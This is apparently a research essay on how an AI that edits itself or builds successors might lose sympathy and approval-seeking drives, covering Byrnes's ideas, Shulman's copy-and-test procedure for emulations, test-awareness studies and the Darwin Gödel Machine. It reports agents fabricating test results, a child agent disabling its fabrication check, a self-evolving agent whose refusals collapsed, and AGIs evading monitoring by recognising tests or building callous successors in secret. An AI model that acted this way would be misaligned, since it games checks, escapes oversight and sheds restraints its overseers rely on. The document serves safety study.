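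In a reply to a reader, he compares distress at another person's suffering to litter in a park. People may pick up a single piece but walk away from a huge heap. The reader had said that they suppressed their empathy while growing up because it was exhausting, and that they were happy to feel less of it now. This is one person's account, but an AGI that could edit itself might suppress its empathy much more thoroughly. A successor could offer partial relief by taking over contact with the volunteers, so that the original would have fewer new reasons to feel guilty.

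The fear of a botched edit also applies only when the AGI edits itself. In Byrnes's circuit, a mistake could be very serious because the friend-or-enemy setting determines whether another person's suffering feels bad or good. An AGI that meant to make itself indifferent might instead make itself cruel. If it made the same mistake on a copy, the unedited original could still recognise the mistake.

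### What a copy would keep and a new design would lack

Suppose the original makes a copy and removes both social rewards from its reward function. The copy's inherited compassion would fade only gradually. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. He argues that a desire lasts only while it predicts reward, and that the brain promptly unlearns it once it no longer does. For example, someone who finds an activity completely miserable might repeat it once, but probably not ten times.

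A simple learning rule, much simpler than anything in a brain-like AGI, illustrates the process. Let V be how good the copy expects it to feel when a patient recovers, and r the reward that it actually gets. After each recovery, it updates its expectation:

V_new = V + α(r − V)

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Without Sympathy Reward, r is 0, so after n recoveries the original value shrinks to V(1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.1, about half of the value is gone after 7 recoveries and about nine tenths after 22.

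The copy loses its compassion through experience, so a copy that never met any patients would keep its concern for them longer. A copy that dealt with trial volunteers every day might become callous towards them before it became callous towards people in situations it rarely encountered, depending on how far it generalised from one group to another. Some of its kindness could last because it was useful, for instance if treating colleagues well got it better data.

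The copy might also object to the original's edit. Byrnes argues that an agent of this kind wants to preserve its current desires rather than the reward function that produced them. A copy that still cared about patients could foresee that its new reward function would eventually make it stop caring, so it would have a reason to restore the old code or ask the original to do so. Its resistance would weaken as its compassion faded. Pride would probably add less to this resistance, if Byrnes is right that Approval Reward does little to preserve desires.

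Removing Approval Reward could also slow the vaccine work. Byrnes thinks that people rarely do something unpleasant purely for a distant benefit. For example, an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor takes a chemistry class largely because the plan makes them feel proud today. A copy that had persisted with the vaccine partly out of pride would lose that motivation. Byrnes does not think that long-term planning requires Approval Reward, and he expects AGIs without it to act directly on their preferences about the future. But a copy that had learned to work with the help of pride might not adjust at once, so the original could be wrong to estimate that a colder mind would finish years sooner.

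A new design would have no inherited compassion to lose, so it would have no reason of this kind to object. If the original wanted the new agent to care about people, it could start by copying its own reward function into the agent. This would give it an advantage over today's human designers, who have no such function to copy. The copied function might still not produce the same values. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that human social instincts have always developed in a human body and culture and at human speed, so the same drives could lead an AGI to behave differently. The new agent could also come to care about different things if it learned from different experiences.

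An AGI could keep both social rewards and still stop caring about humans if it changed whose feelings and opinions mattered to it. In a comment on the *6 reasons* post, one reader described replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional type of person they had chosen. Afterwards they were much less selfless, felt proud of doing things for their own benefit, and were hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. They called the result a mess. Another reader observed that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and asked whether an AGI would come to see human approval the same way.

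Being able to build successors would make such a change easier, because the successors could be a new audience. Byrnes thinks powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies partly because it feels nice, and partly because underlings care so much about an important person's approval that they become flunkies. An AGI could build minds that admired it whatever it did. Its Approval Reward would still work as designed, but the AGI would no longer need to behave in ways humans approved of.

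The AGI could also try to obtain the reward directly. A third reader noted that an AGI, unlike a person, might be able to edit the part of its mind that judges it, and asked whether it would. Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in an AGI, but no proof that it would fail. He also describes the extreme case of an agent that desires reward itself, which would want to keep that desire while rewriting its reward function to return infinity. Like the hedonistic agent in the formal models, it would benefit only by changing itself.

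### Whether Byrnes's plans would survive

In his 2026 post, Byrnes suggests choosing whose approval an AGI wants. In a footnote to that suggestion, he accepts that an AGI could eventually undo its designers' decisions by modifying itself or building a successor. He still thinks that all his plans would be "reflectively stable, if they work at all", but adds that he may be missing something and "didn't think about it too carefully".

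The claim is most plausible for desires that grow from sympathy, because the AGI would have the usual goal-preserving reasons to keep them and pass them on to its successors. It is less convincing for pride, because Byrnes himself argues that Approval Reward creates no particular force for preserving desires.

Byrnes allows for some exceptions. Approval Reward can make people want to impress someone in the future, and like other desires about the future, this one gives them a reason to preserve it. People's values can also influence whom they admire, and the people they admire then reinforce those values. He thinks this can mildly lock desires in.

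Competing desires need not make an AGI unstable either. An agent that wanted both X and Y could get more X by deleting its desire for Y, but Byrnes tentatively thinks it would keep pursuing both. He reasons that an agent can value each extra amount of X or Y less than the one before. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between two projects and scores the result as ln X + ln Y, where ln is the natural logarithm and X and Y are the hours spent on each. An even split scores about 3.2 and a nine-to-one split about 2.2, so the agent would refuse to become a mind that neglected one project for the other. Byrnes was discussing AGIs without Approval Reward, but the research AGI could balance quick results against the safety of volunteers in the same way.

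Byrnes sets out several doubts in the main part of the 2026 post as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suggests that people behave well because there is always some chance that others will find out if they don't. Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty, but when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover.

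The optimist replies that Byrnes readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident he is right, even when he knows they will think less of him. This suggests he mainly cares about being honest and correct. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way, and he hopes the desire-first pathway can achieve this.

This hope is much weaker if the AGI builds successors in secret. It could train a callous agent with no human watching and delete the agent if the experiment went badly. Byrnes argues that people do not immediately stop fearing disapproval when they believe nobody will find out. But he does not claim that the fear would last forever, and an AGI that ran many secret experiments without consequences might gradually lose it.

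The optimist suggests adjusting the AGI so that it does not need occasional contact with people who could catch it out. The pessimist doubts that this would work. If the AGI's gut feelings about right and wrong keep changing in response to new feedback, new technologies will eventually create situations where that feedback no longer matches what the designers intended. If the feelings stop changing, they will no longer mean what they once did as the AGI's understanding of the world changes.

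The pessimist also worries that desires about outcomes will eventually override pride. An AGI that wanted to fill the world with bliss, but also wanted to follow social norms, might slowly change the norms until they allowed it. Building successors could have a similar result. The research AGI might build an assistant that shortened its safety pauses slightly, see that its colleagues did not mind, and let that assistant design the next one. After many generations the pauses might disappear, even though no agent in the series had made a change that seemed shameful at the time.

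The optimist answers that an AGI with foresight could notice such a pattern and object to it out of pride. He also argues that Sympathy Reward should have a suitable strength, since a very weak one would have no effect and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else. Byrnes does not know what that strength is. He no longer considers the problem impossible in principle, but he still thinks it could make a plan fail.

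Byrnes's "value drift dilemma" is whether designers should make some of an AGI's values permanent. If they lock in nothing, not even the view that torture is bad, they cannot predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock in that view, they prevent moral growth and build something that may break down in a changed world. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He leans towards leaving values open because human societies already live with this uncertainty, and he trusts that the AGI could use foresight to protect the values it considers important.

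Successors complicate both options. Locking a value into one AGI is of limited use if that AGI can build a new design without the lock. If designers leave the AGI's values open, a modified copy will inherit whatever values the original holds when it makes the copy, except any the original chooses to change.

A commenter on the post suggested an AI that tries to predict where the whole process of self-modification will lead before it makes each change. It could reject a change that would eventually lead to torture. The commenter thought that an AI that automatically changed itself in response to human feedback would be much less tied to its starting values. But the AI should not protect every arbitrary value it started with, so it would also need a decent starting point and some willingness to defer to people. To prevent the research AGI from building a callous successor, such a system would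 have to treat building a new agent as part of the process it was predicting.

Byrnes told another reader that a useful discussion of how Approval Reward might fail through self-modification or successors would need a much more concrete design. That would mean listing the parts of the AGI's code that programmers could adjust and considering what to do with each. He says his 2026 post is still very far from a complete plan.

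## Brain emulations that test changes on thousands of copies

A brain emulation is a hypothetical program that copies the workings of a human brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Its drives would come from a real person, which would make it a more definite case than Byrnes's AGI in one respect. An accurate emulation of a kind and honest scientist would start out kind and honest, even if nobody understood sympathy well enough to program it.

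Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, report that simulations of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, have only recently begun to work, and they reproduce only a few kinds of behaviour, imperfectly. A supercomputer has simulated the resting activity of a human-sized cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, but it ran 600 times slower than real time. Bradley and Saad think detailed emulations of a whole human brain may be decades away, if they ever arrive, although other kinds of AI could speed up the research.

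Emulations are still a useful case because Carl Shulman has described how they could experiment on copies of themselves. An emulated malaria researcher with the same two drawbacks as the research AGI could use his procedure to look for a version of itself without them.

### Save, copy, alter, test and delete

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, was mainly concerned with economics and politics. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that cared more about their own survival, largely because they could copy and delete their members freely. His suggestions for raising productivity and for securing loyalty combine into a procedure with six steps:

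1. Save the emulation's complete state at a good moment, such as when it is rested and working at its best.
2. Make thousands or millions of copies from the saved state.
3. Change the copies in different ways. Some might receive different training, while others might get software changes that imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences.
4. Test the results. To learn about a copy's motives, give it psychological tests, put it in staged situations and observe its software directly.
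5. Use the best copies as the template for the next round, and delete the others to free the computers they run on.
6. Replace each working copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short time, before its values can drift.

Shulman expects most software changes of this kind to leave a copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part disrupts others. She warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

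An emulation that tests changes on copies can fail many times and keep one success. Suppose only one change in a thousand helps. An emulation that tried a random change on itself would almost certainly not improve and might end up worse off. If it tried 5,000 different changes on copies, it would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that helped. Coding agents already use a simple version of this method on their own code, where little is lost if a copy fails.

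The last step, resetting, can preserve any values that the saved state contains. Salamon jokes that Big Brother could use it to keep a person's goals as they were. A laboratory could also use it to keep its emulated researcher kind. But resetting also erases anything the emulation has learned and not written down. Shulman suggests saving a new state once the emulation has learned what it needs for a long job, but that state would also contain any changes in its values since the previous save.

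Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extends Shulman's idea from emulations to AGIs and to minds that alter their own motives. He thinks an AGI might modify itself more easily than an emulation, because its designers could make it easy to understand and let it read its own design documents. An emulation might have to alter a brain that nobody fully understood.

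Sotala's main worry is "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. In his example, an emulation distressed about its friends dying gives itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may not want anyone to repair it. Even a mind that avoids wireheading could make itself worse at pursuing its original goals. As precautions, Sotala suggests that the mind could try to prove formally that a change would leave its goals intact, or it could make modified copies and test them intensively.

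A proof would cover every situation that met its assumptions, including ones nobody had thought of. But somebody would first have to write down the mind's goals precisely enough to prove something about them, and an emulation's goals are spread through a copied brain. Testing doesn't require writing the goals down, because the original can watch a modified copy and decide whether it likes how the copy behaves. However, the original learns only about the situations it has tried.

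It also matters which mind makes that judgment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could examine the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. They worry that people will change their motives and regret it too late, because the new motives lead them to resist changing back. The emulation in Sotala's example would report that it was happy and its friends were well, but its earlier self would know that the friends were dead.

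### Hanson's doubts about editing values

The economist Robin Hanson criticised Shulman's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He takes Shulman to assume that a mind's values would fit into a fairly small, fixed file that every copy could share. Hanson doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change independently, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources.

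In the discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one commenter thought this point, if true, would be enough to undermine Shulman's argument. Another replied that the parts of future systems will pool their knowledge, so they are unlikely to evolve independently. Hanson answered that he meant only that the parts would not be completely interdependent.

If Hanson is right, no edit would remove sympathy without changing other traits. Successes would be rarer, but the procedure would still work. A dog breeder can produce gentler dogs without knowing which genes make them gentle, and an emulation could select colder copies by watching how they behave. But the breeder also gets whatever traits come with gentleness, so the emulation would have to test its copies for much more than sympathy.

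Hanson's objection applies more strongly to learned values than to innate drives. If Byrnes is right that the two sit in different parts of the brain, an emulation might be able to edit its drives without changing its learned values, provided it could find the right cells.

Hanson also thinks that constant resetting would hold back innovation. If copies adapt to different tasks, what they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy that specialised in it. An emulation under competitive pressure might therefore reset less often and accept more value drift.

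His third criticism concerns engineered loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he expects that pushing human minds further in this direction would weaken something else, such as mental agility. An emulation that removed its sympathy could face a similar problem. If evolution balanced sympathy against other traits, the modified copy might lose abilities that the original had not connected with sympathy, such as skill at predicting what colleagues will do.

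Hanson also argues that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes at lower cost than shared values. Shulman replied in the same discussion that he did not presume emulations would come first, and thought they probably would not. His paper explored what would happen if they did, and he considered some of its points relevant to other kinds of digital mind. His reply doesn't address whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind.

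### How much a thousand clean trials prove

Suppose the emulated researcher makes the same edit to 1,000 copies, gives each one a different trial, and sees no failures. The edit might still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n copies pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on p by asking which failure rate would make this result only 5% likely:

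(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

If an emulation tests a change on 1,000 copies and none fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, at least one copy would fail in more than 95% of such tests. With 100 copies the bound is about 3%, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

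When a single failure could be catastrophic, testing requires many trials. The research AGI would build a callous successor only if the chance of escape was below about 1 in 8,000. To get the upper bound on that chance below this limit by testing alone, it would need about 24,000 trials without an escape. It would also need a test environment where an escape could do no harm, and a copy's behaviour there might not match its behaviour outside.

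The emulation also has to decide whether testing is worth the cost. Suppose a successful edit is worth 10 by its own values, a failed edit costs it 1,000, and the chance of failure is 2%. Testing costs 1. To keep the sums simple, assume that the tests never reject a good edit and that a failure they catch does no further damage. If they catch a share d of failures, the expected value of testing the edit and adopting it if it passes is:

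0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × (1 − d) × 1,000 − 1

| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss from failures | Cost of testing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit in place without testing | 9.8 | 20 | 0 | −10.2 |
| Test on copies, catching 95% of failures | 9.8 | 1 | 1 | +7.8 |
| Test on copies, catching 20% of failures | 9.8 | 16 | 1 | −7.2 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing changes on copies is better than editing in place if it catches more than 5% of failures. It must catch more than 56% to be better than making no change.

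The emulation has to estimate what share of failures its tests catch. If it believes they catch 95% when they really catch 20%, it will go ahead expecting a gain of 7.8 and face an expected loss of 7.2. Without copies it would have changed nothing, because editing in place looked so bad, so the false confidence it got from testing copies would have left it worse off. The example also covers only one change, and a small chance of missing a failure adds up over many changes.

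### Faults that all the copies share

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, but trials on copies of the same mind are not. Two identical copies that receive the same inputs and the same random numbers will do the same thing, so the second trial adds no information. Even if every copy faces a different situation, they all have the same brain, past and edit. If the edit makes them easy to manipulate through flattery and none of the trials involves flattery, all 1,000 will pass.

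Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that resemble one another. It replaces the number of trials, n, with an effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of any two trials. If ρ is only 0.01, 1,000 copies provide as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. Ten thousand copies are equivalent to only 99 independent ones and lower the bound to about 3%. More copies would hardly help after that, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. The emulation would learn more by inventing new kinds of trial than by repeating the same ones with more copies.

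An emulation may not be good at inventing tests for its copies, because it shares many of their blind spots. A researcher who has never noticed that praise makes him reckless will not think to test for that. Someone who isn't a copy, such as a human member of the laboratory's staff, would be more likely to look for such a weakness.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological vulnerabilities, which an attacker could then use against every copy of the same mind. Someone who stole one copy of the emulated researcher could look for such vulnerabilities in private for as long as they liked.

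Some faults take time to appear. Under the learning rule in the earlier example, a copy without Sympathy Reward would still have almost three quarters of its inherited compassion after three patients had recovered, so a short trial would miss the change. Sotala accepts that some modifications could cause unseen long-term problems, and suggests testing each copy over an extended period. A copy run on a fast computer at a thousand times human speed could live through ten simulated years in under four days, but it would need convincing simulated patients and colleagues throughout.

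Other faults appear only when a mind gains power. A copy with no authority cannot show how it would treat people if it controlled the world's supply of a vaccine. The testers could give it real authority, which would create the risk they are trying to avoid, or make it believe that it had some.

### When a copy recognises the test

Bradley and Saad describe a test of this kind in a fictional story about Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her often tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world, then gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself, change her goals or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Bradley and Saad note that Emma could realise she was in a secure facility and behave well there to improve her chances of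 release.

Researchers have measured how well language models, which are not emulations, recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

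Li and colleagues measured an ability that models show when asked directly. A model with this ability might never check whether it is being tested, or it might detect a test and behave the same way anyway.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often in situations designed to tempt it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess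 a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though nobody yet knows by how much.

Copies that recognize a simulation can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions there have no consequences. An emulation could similarly delete a good copy that misbehaved only because it recognized the simulation.

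An emulation would have some advantages as a tester. It could restart a copy from the same saved state before every trial, so the copy would have no memory of earlier trials. If a copy noticed a flaw in the simulation, the original could correct it and start again. The original could also monitor the copy's software for signs that the copy had recognized the test without revealing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical tool could use the internal activity of all six language models it studied to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance.

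The original's memories are a disadvantage because every copy has them. Suppose the original plans to test 1,000 copies and then put one to work, and it saves its state after making the plan. Each copy will remember the plan and conclude that it has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being in a test. A callous copy would then have good reason to act kindly in every trial. It would also act kindly when it first started work, until it found evidence that the patients were real. The original could use a state it saved before it had the idea, but that state would lack its latest learning, and a copy that knew itself well might guess the plan anyway.

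### Side effects and the intended effect

Testing on copies helps an original that fears an accident, but not one that objects to the purpose of the edit. Suppose the emulated researcher values its own sympathy and tests 1,000 copies without it, and they all stay sane, work faster and feel nothing for the volunteers. By the original's standards they have all failed, so the chance of failure in the expected-value example would be 100%, and testing would only confirm that the original should not make the edit.

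Good tests would therefore make goal preservation more reliable. An emulation might edit a copy to improve its concentration and discover that the edit had also weakened its sympathy. If it had edited itself instead, it might never have noticed the loss, or might no longer have cared. Under the veto that Bostrom and Shulman propose, the saved state, which still has its sympathy, would reject the change.

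Test results could change the original researcher's mind if it valued sympathy mainly for its good effects. It might have refused to remove its sympathy because it expected a cold copy to hurt volunteers. That objection would weaken if the copies treated volunteers well throughout the trials. But the original should trust this kind of result least. A copy might treat volunteers well because its inherited compassion had not yet faded, because it had no power to misuse, or because it knew the original was watching.

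### The moral cost of testing and deletion

If Shulman is right that most changes would do harm, a search for a better mind would produce thousands of confused or mentally ill copies, each with the original's memories. The original would have to deceive many of them and delete nearly all. An AGI whose social drives responded only to people might feel nothing about this, but an emulated human would probably see the copies as people much like itself.

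Bostrom and Shulman think that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious. They also think that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, an experiment in which 1,000 copies each spend an hour in terror causes 1,000 hours of terror, even if the copies are identical.

Whether deleting a copy amounts to killing someone depends on what survival involves. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is "Relation R" rather than personal identity. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections between a person at different times, or overlapping chains of such connections. In Parfit's Teletransporter case, a machine destroys someone's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned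 towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

Someone who agreed with Parfit might not be troubled by deleting a copy an hour after its creation, because the saved state would preserve everything except that hour. Shulman compares this to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing. He acknowledges that the survey question concerned a person's future self, not "copy-siblings", copies that share an ancestor and exist side by side.

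The comparison works best for short trials of unaltered copies. A copy that has lived through a simulated decade would lose ten years of its life. A copy without sympathy might share the original's memories but differ in what it wanted and how it felt about other people, so less of it would live on in the original. Yet long trials and trials of altered copies would reveal the most, because compassion takes time to fade and the purpose of the experiment is to test alterations. Relation R is a view about survival, so it does not justify making a copy suffer.

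Shulman suggests that an emulation could also accept deletion for the sake of a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her projects. The emulated researcher might likewise accept the deletion of its copies because it wanted a vaccine. But the sacrifice seems worthwhile partly because the researcher cares about patients, and the edit it is testing would remove that concern. The edited copies would have less reason to accept deletion, so the original would need physical control of the computers they ran on.

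Shulman and Hanson had argued about mass deletion in 2008, after Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*. Shulman asked whether millions of copies of a programmer called Alice would peacefully accept losing their computers to newer copies called Bob. Hanson replied that people in many poor societies had accepted early death and great inequality, and he listed ways to prevent revolts. Employers could choose emulations that had never revolted, even in simulations of a revolt, and could have other copies of the same mind own the hardware and "pull the plug". Shulman agreed that these methods could work, but concluded that Hanson's scenario depended on powerful means of control.

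Hanson suggested that the original would decide to delete the copies in these experiments. This might make deletion easier to accept, since the person deciding would have the same memories as the copies. But Hanson also doubted that copies would always cooperate, and pointed out that twins fight.

The original could try to solve the problem by consenting before it made any copies. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, imagines social scientists paying digital people to make copies of themselves that try out different cities or ways of life. It argues that such experiments could be good or bad, depending on how well scientific ethics protected informed consent. Every copy of the emulated researcher would remember agreeing to the tests, but would therefore also know about them. The researcher could agree to tests at unannounced times, much as patients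 in a drug trial agree that they might receive a placebo, but each copy would still have reason to suspect it was being tested.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect anyone when somebody has engineered it. If an original kept only the copies that were content to be test subjects, round after round, it would be engineering consent even if it never forced anyone.

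Deception is a separate problem for an original that takes pride in honesty. If it convinced a copy that a simulated hospital was real, the original itself would be lying, not an assistant. Bradley and Saad list deception and destruction among ten ways Emma's makers wrong her. They reject self-defence as an excuse because the company knew she would be dangerous when it created her.

Storing the copies would avoid some of the harm of deletion. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving enough information about the most advanced current AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on this may be reasonable. An emulation could do the same with its failed copies, in the hope that someone could eventually repair them. Storage would not undo their suffering, and it would leave files containing callous minds that someone else could steal and run.

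Anders Sandberg, who helped write the technical roadmap for emulation that Shulman relies on, argues in a passage quoted by BioEdge that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is wrong to do so to an equivalent emulation. He says that if people were not allowed to switch failed emulations off, there might be many emulated "patients" that used a lot of resources and had no realistic chance of a cure. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that there would be a duty to care for emulations damaged by early, flawed scans. If the emulated researcher made 10,000 altered copies and nine tenths of them were impaired, it would have 9,000 patients to look after.

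These drawbacks matter most to a mind that still has sympathy, so they help protect an emulation's social drives. The protection would be weaker in a competitive market. Shulman expects that if anyone could copy emulations freely, wages would fall until they only just paid for computing power, and even a modest advantage in productivity would let one lineage drive out the others. Emulations might then have to adopt changes that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values. A lineage that was too compassionate to experiment on its copies could lose out to one that was willing to.

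Regulation could prevent this, although Shulman thinks countries with strict rules might fall behind those without them. He suggests making the first emulations as benevolent as possible through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that they would want to restrain the competition. The same methods could then help preserve their sympathy, if the people running the tests wanted to keep it.

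## Coding agents that improve by editing copies of themselves

Programmers already run a version of Shulman's procedure on software, though nobody can yet run it on an emulated brain. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks, and because it is a program, it can also work on its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which coding agents make modified copies of themselves, and scores on programming tests influence which copies the system builds on. These agents have no social drives to lose, but they can have restraints that the tests don't measure, such as refusing harmful requests. Experiments on similar systems show how easily those restraints can disappear.

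### Choosing, editing and testing

Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding Python program that contains the model's instructions, tools and workflow. Agents can rewrite this program, but nothing in the experiment changes the model's learned parameters.

Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. They put it in an archive and repeated these steps:

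1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The system scores the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low. Otherwise the system discards it.

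Zhang and colleagues call this self-modification, but the parent stays in the archive unchanged, so each child is a modified copy.

They used two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks the best agent solved after 80 rounds, and what happened when the researchers changed one part of the system.

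| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. These improvements did not depend on one language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks in the starting program and 59.5% in the improved one.

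### Why it helped to keep weaker copies

The system chooses parents at random, but gives each agent a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

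This matters because an edit can lower the score at first and still be a good basis for later edits. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, notes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that simpler methods might have discarded such ancestors. Shulman's procedure would probably have deleted them. If an original applied the more successful method to its own drives, it would have to keep many minds it disapproved of.

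The archive also limits the damage from bad edits. Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. If an agent edited itself in place with the same success rate, and nobody restored a backup, its chance of still working after ten edits would be 0.513¹⁰, or about 1 in 800. The version without an archive avoided this by going back to the last working agent whenever an edit broke the new one, but it gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

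### The child that defeated its check

The language model sometimes fabricated test results, writing a record of tests that had all passed when it had not run any. Sakana AI explains that the false record then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. They wrote an automatic check for fabricated results and used it to score each child out of 2. One child reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. Its edit had stopped the check from recognising fabrications, although the instructions told agents not to interfere with what the check relied on. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the code was visible.

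The child's score was perfect, so the researchers could not detect the problem from it. They found it because the archive records every change and which agent made it, so they could read what the child had done. Such inspection would work less well on a brain-like AGI, because it would reveal an edit to the reward function but not the resulting changes in learned values.

### How selection by score removes a restraint

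A system that selects copies by score favours any trait that raises the score, including the lack of a restraint that lowers it. Suppose agents that ask a person before taking a risky step solve 45% of tasks, and agents that do not ask solve 50%. The first part of the weight formula gives them values of about 0.38 and 0.50, so the system is about 1.32 times as likely to choose an agent that does not ask.

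In a simplified population, each generation replaces the last, children inherit the trait, and that ratio applies every time. If 1% of agents lack the restraint at the start, about 14% lack it after 10 generations, 74% after 20 and 98% after 30. The real archive would slow this down, because it never deletes a working agent and favours those with few children. But the restraint can still disappear without anyone wanting it gone or even knowing it existed. A restraint that doesn't lower the score can also be lost, because if an edit happens to break it, repairing it wouldn't raise the score.

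Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed a loss of this kind in AFlow, a system that searches for the best sequence of steps to put around a frozen language model. After 20 rounds on programming problems, they gave the highest-scoring version requests for harmful code. It refused 5.6% of them, down from 36.3% for the starting version.

The new version produced three answers and picked one, a seemingly harmless change much like an improvement that the Darwin Gödel Machine had found for itself. When a request was harmful, the selection step could pick the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

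An agent can also lose restraint by adding to its own notes. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise useful strategies from earlier programming tasks. After three rounds, its refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no change to the language model. In a simulated customer service job, another agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began acting on that belief. Byrnes worries that praise could mislead an AGI with Approval Reward in a similar way.

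*SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier work of this kind compared agents before and after they changed, without showing that the changes caused particular failures. This objection applies less to the AFlow result, because Shao and colleagues traced examples of harmful output to the step that picked an answer. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that safety declined when agents learned only from harmless experience. Adding examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but then the agents refused too much.

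### Proof instead of testing

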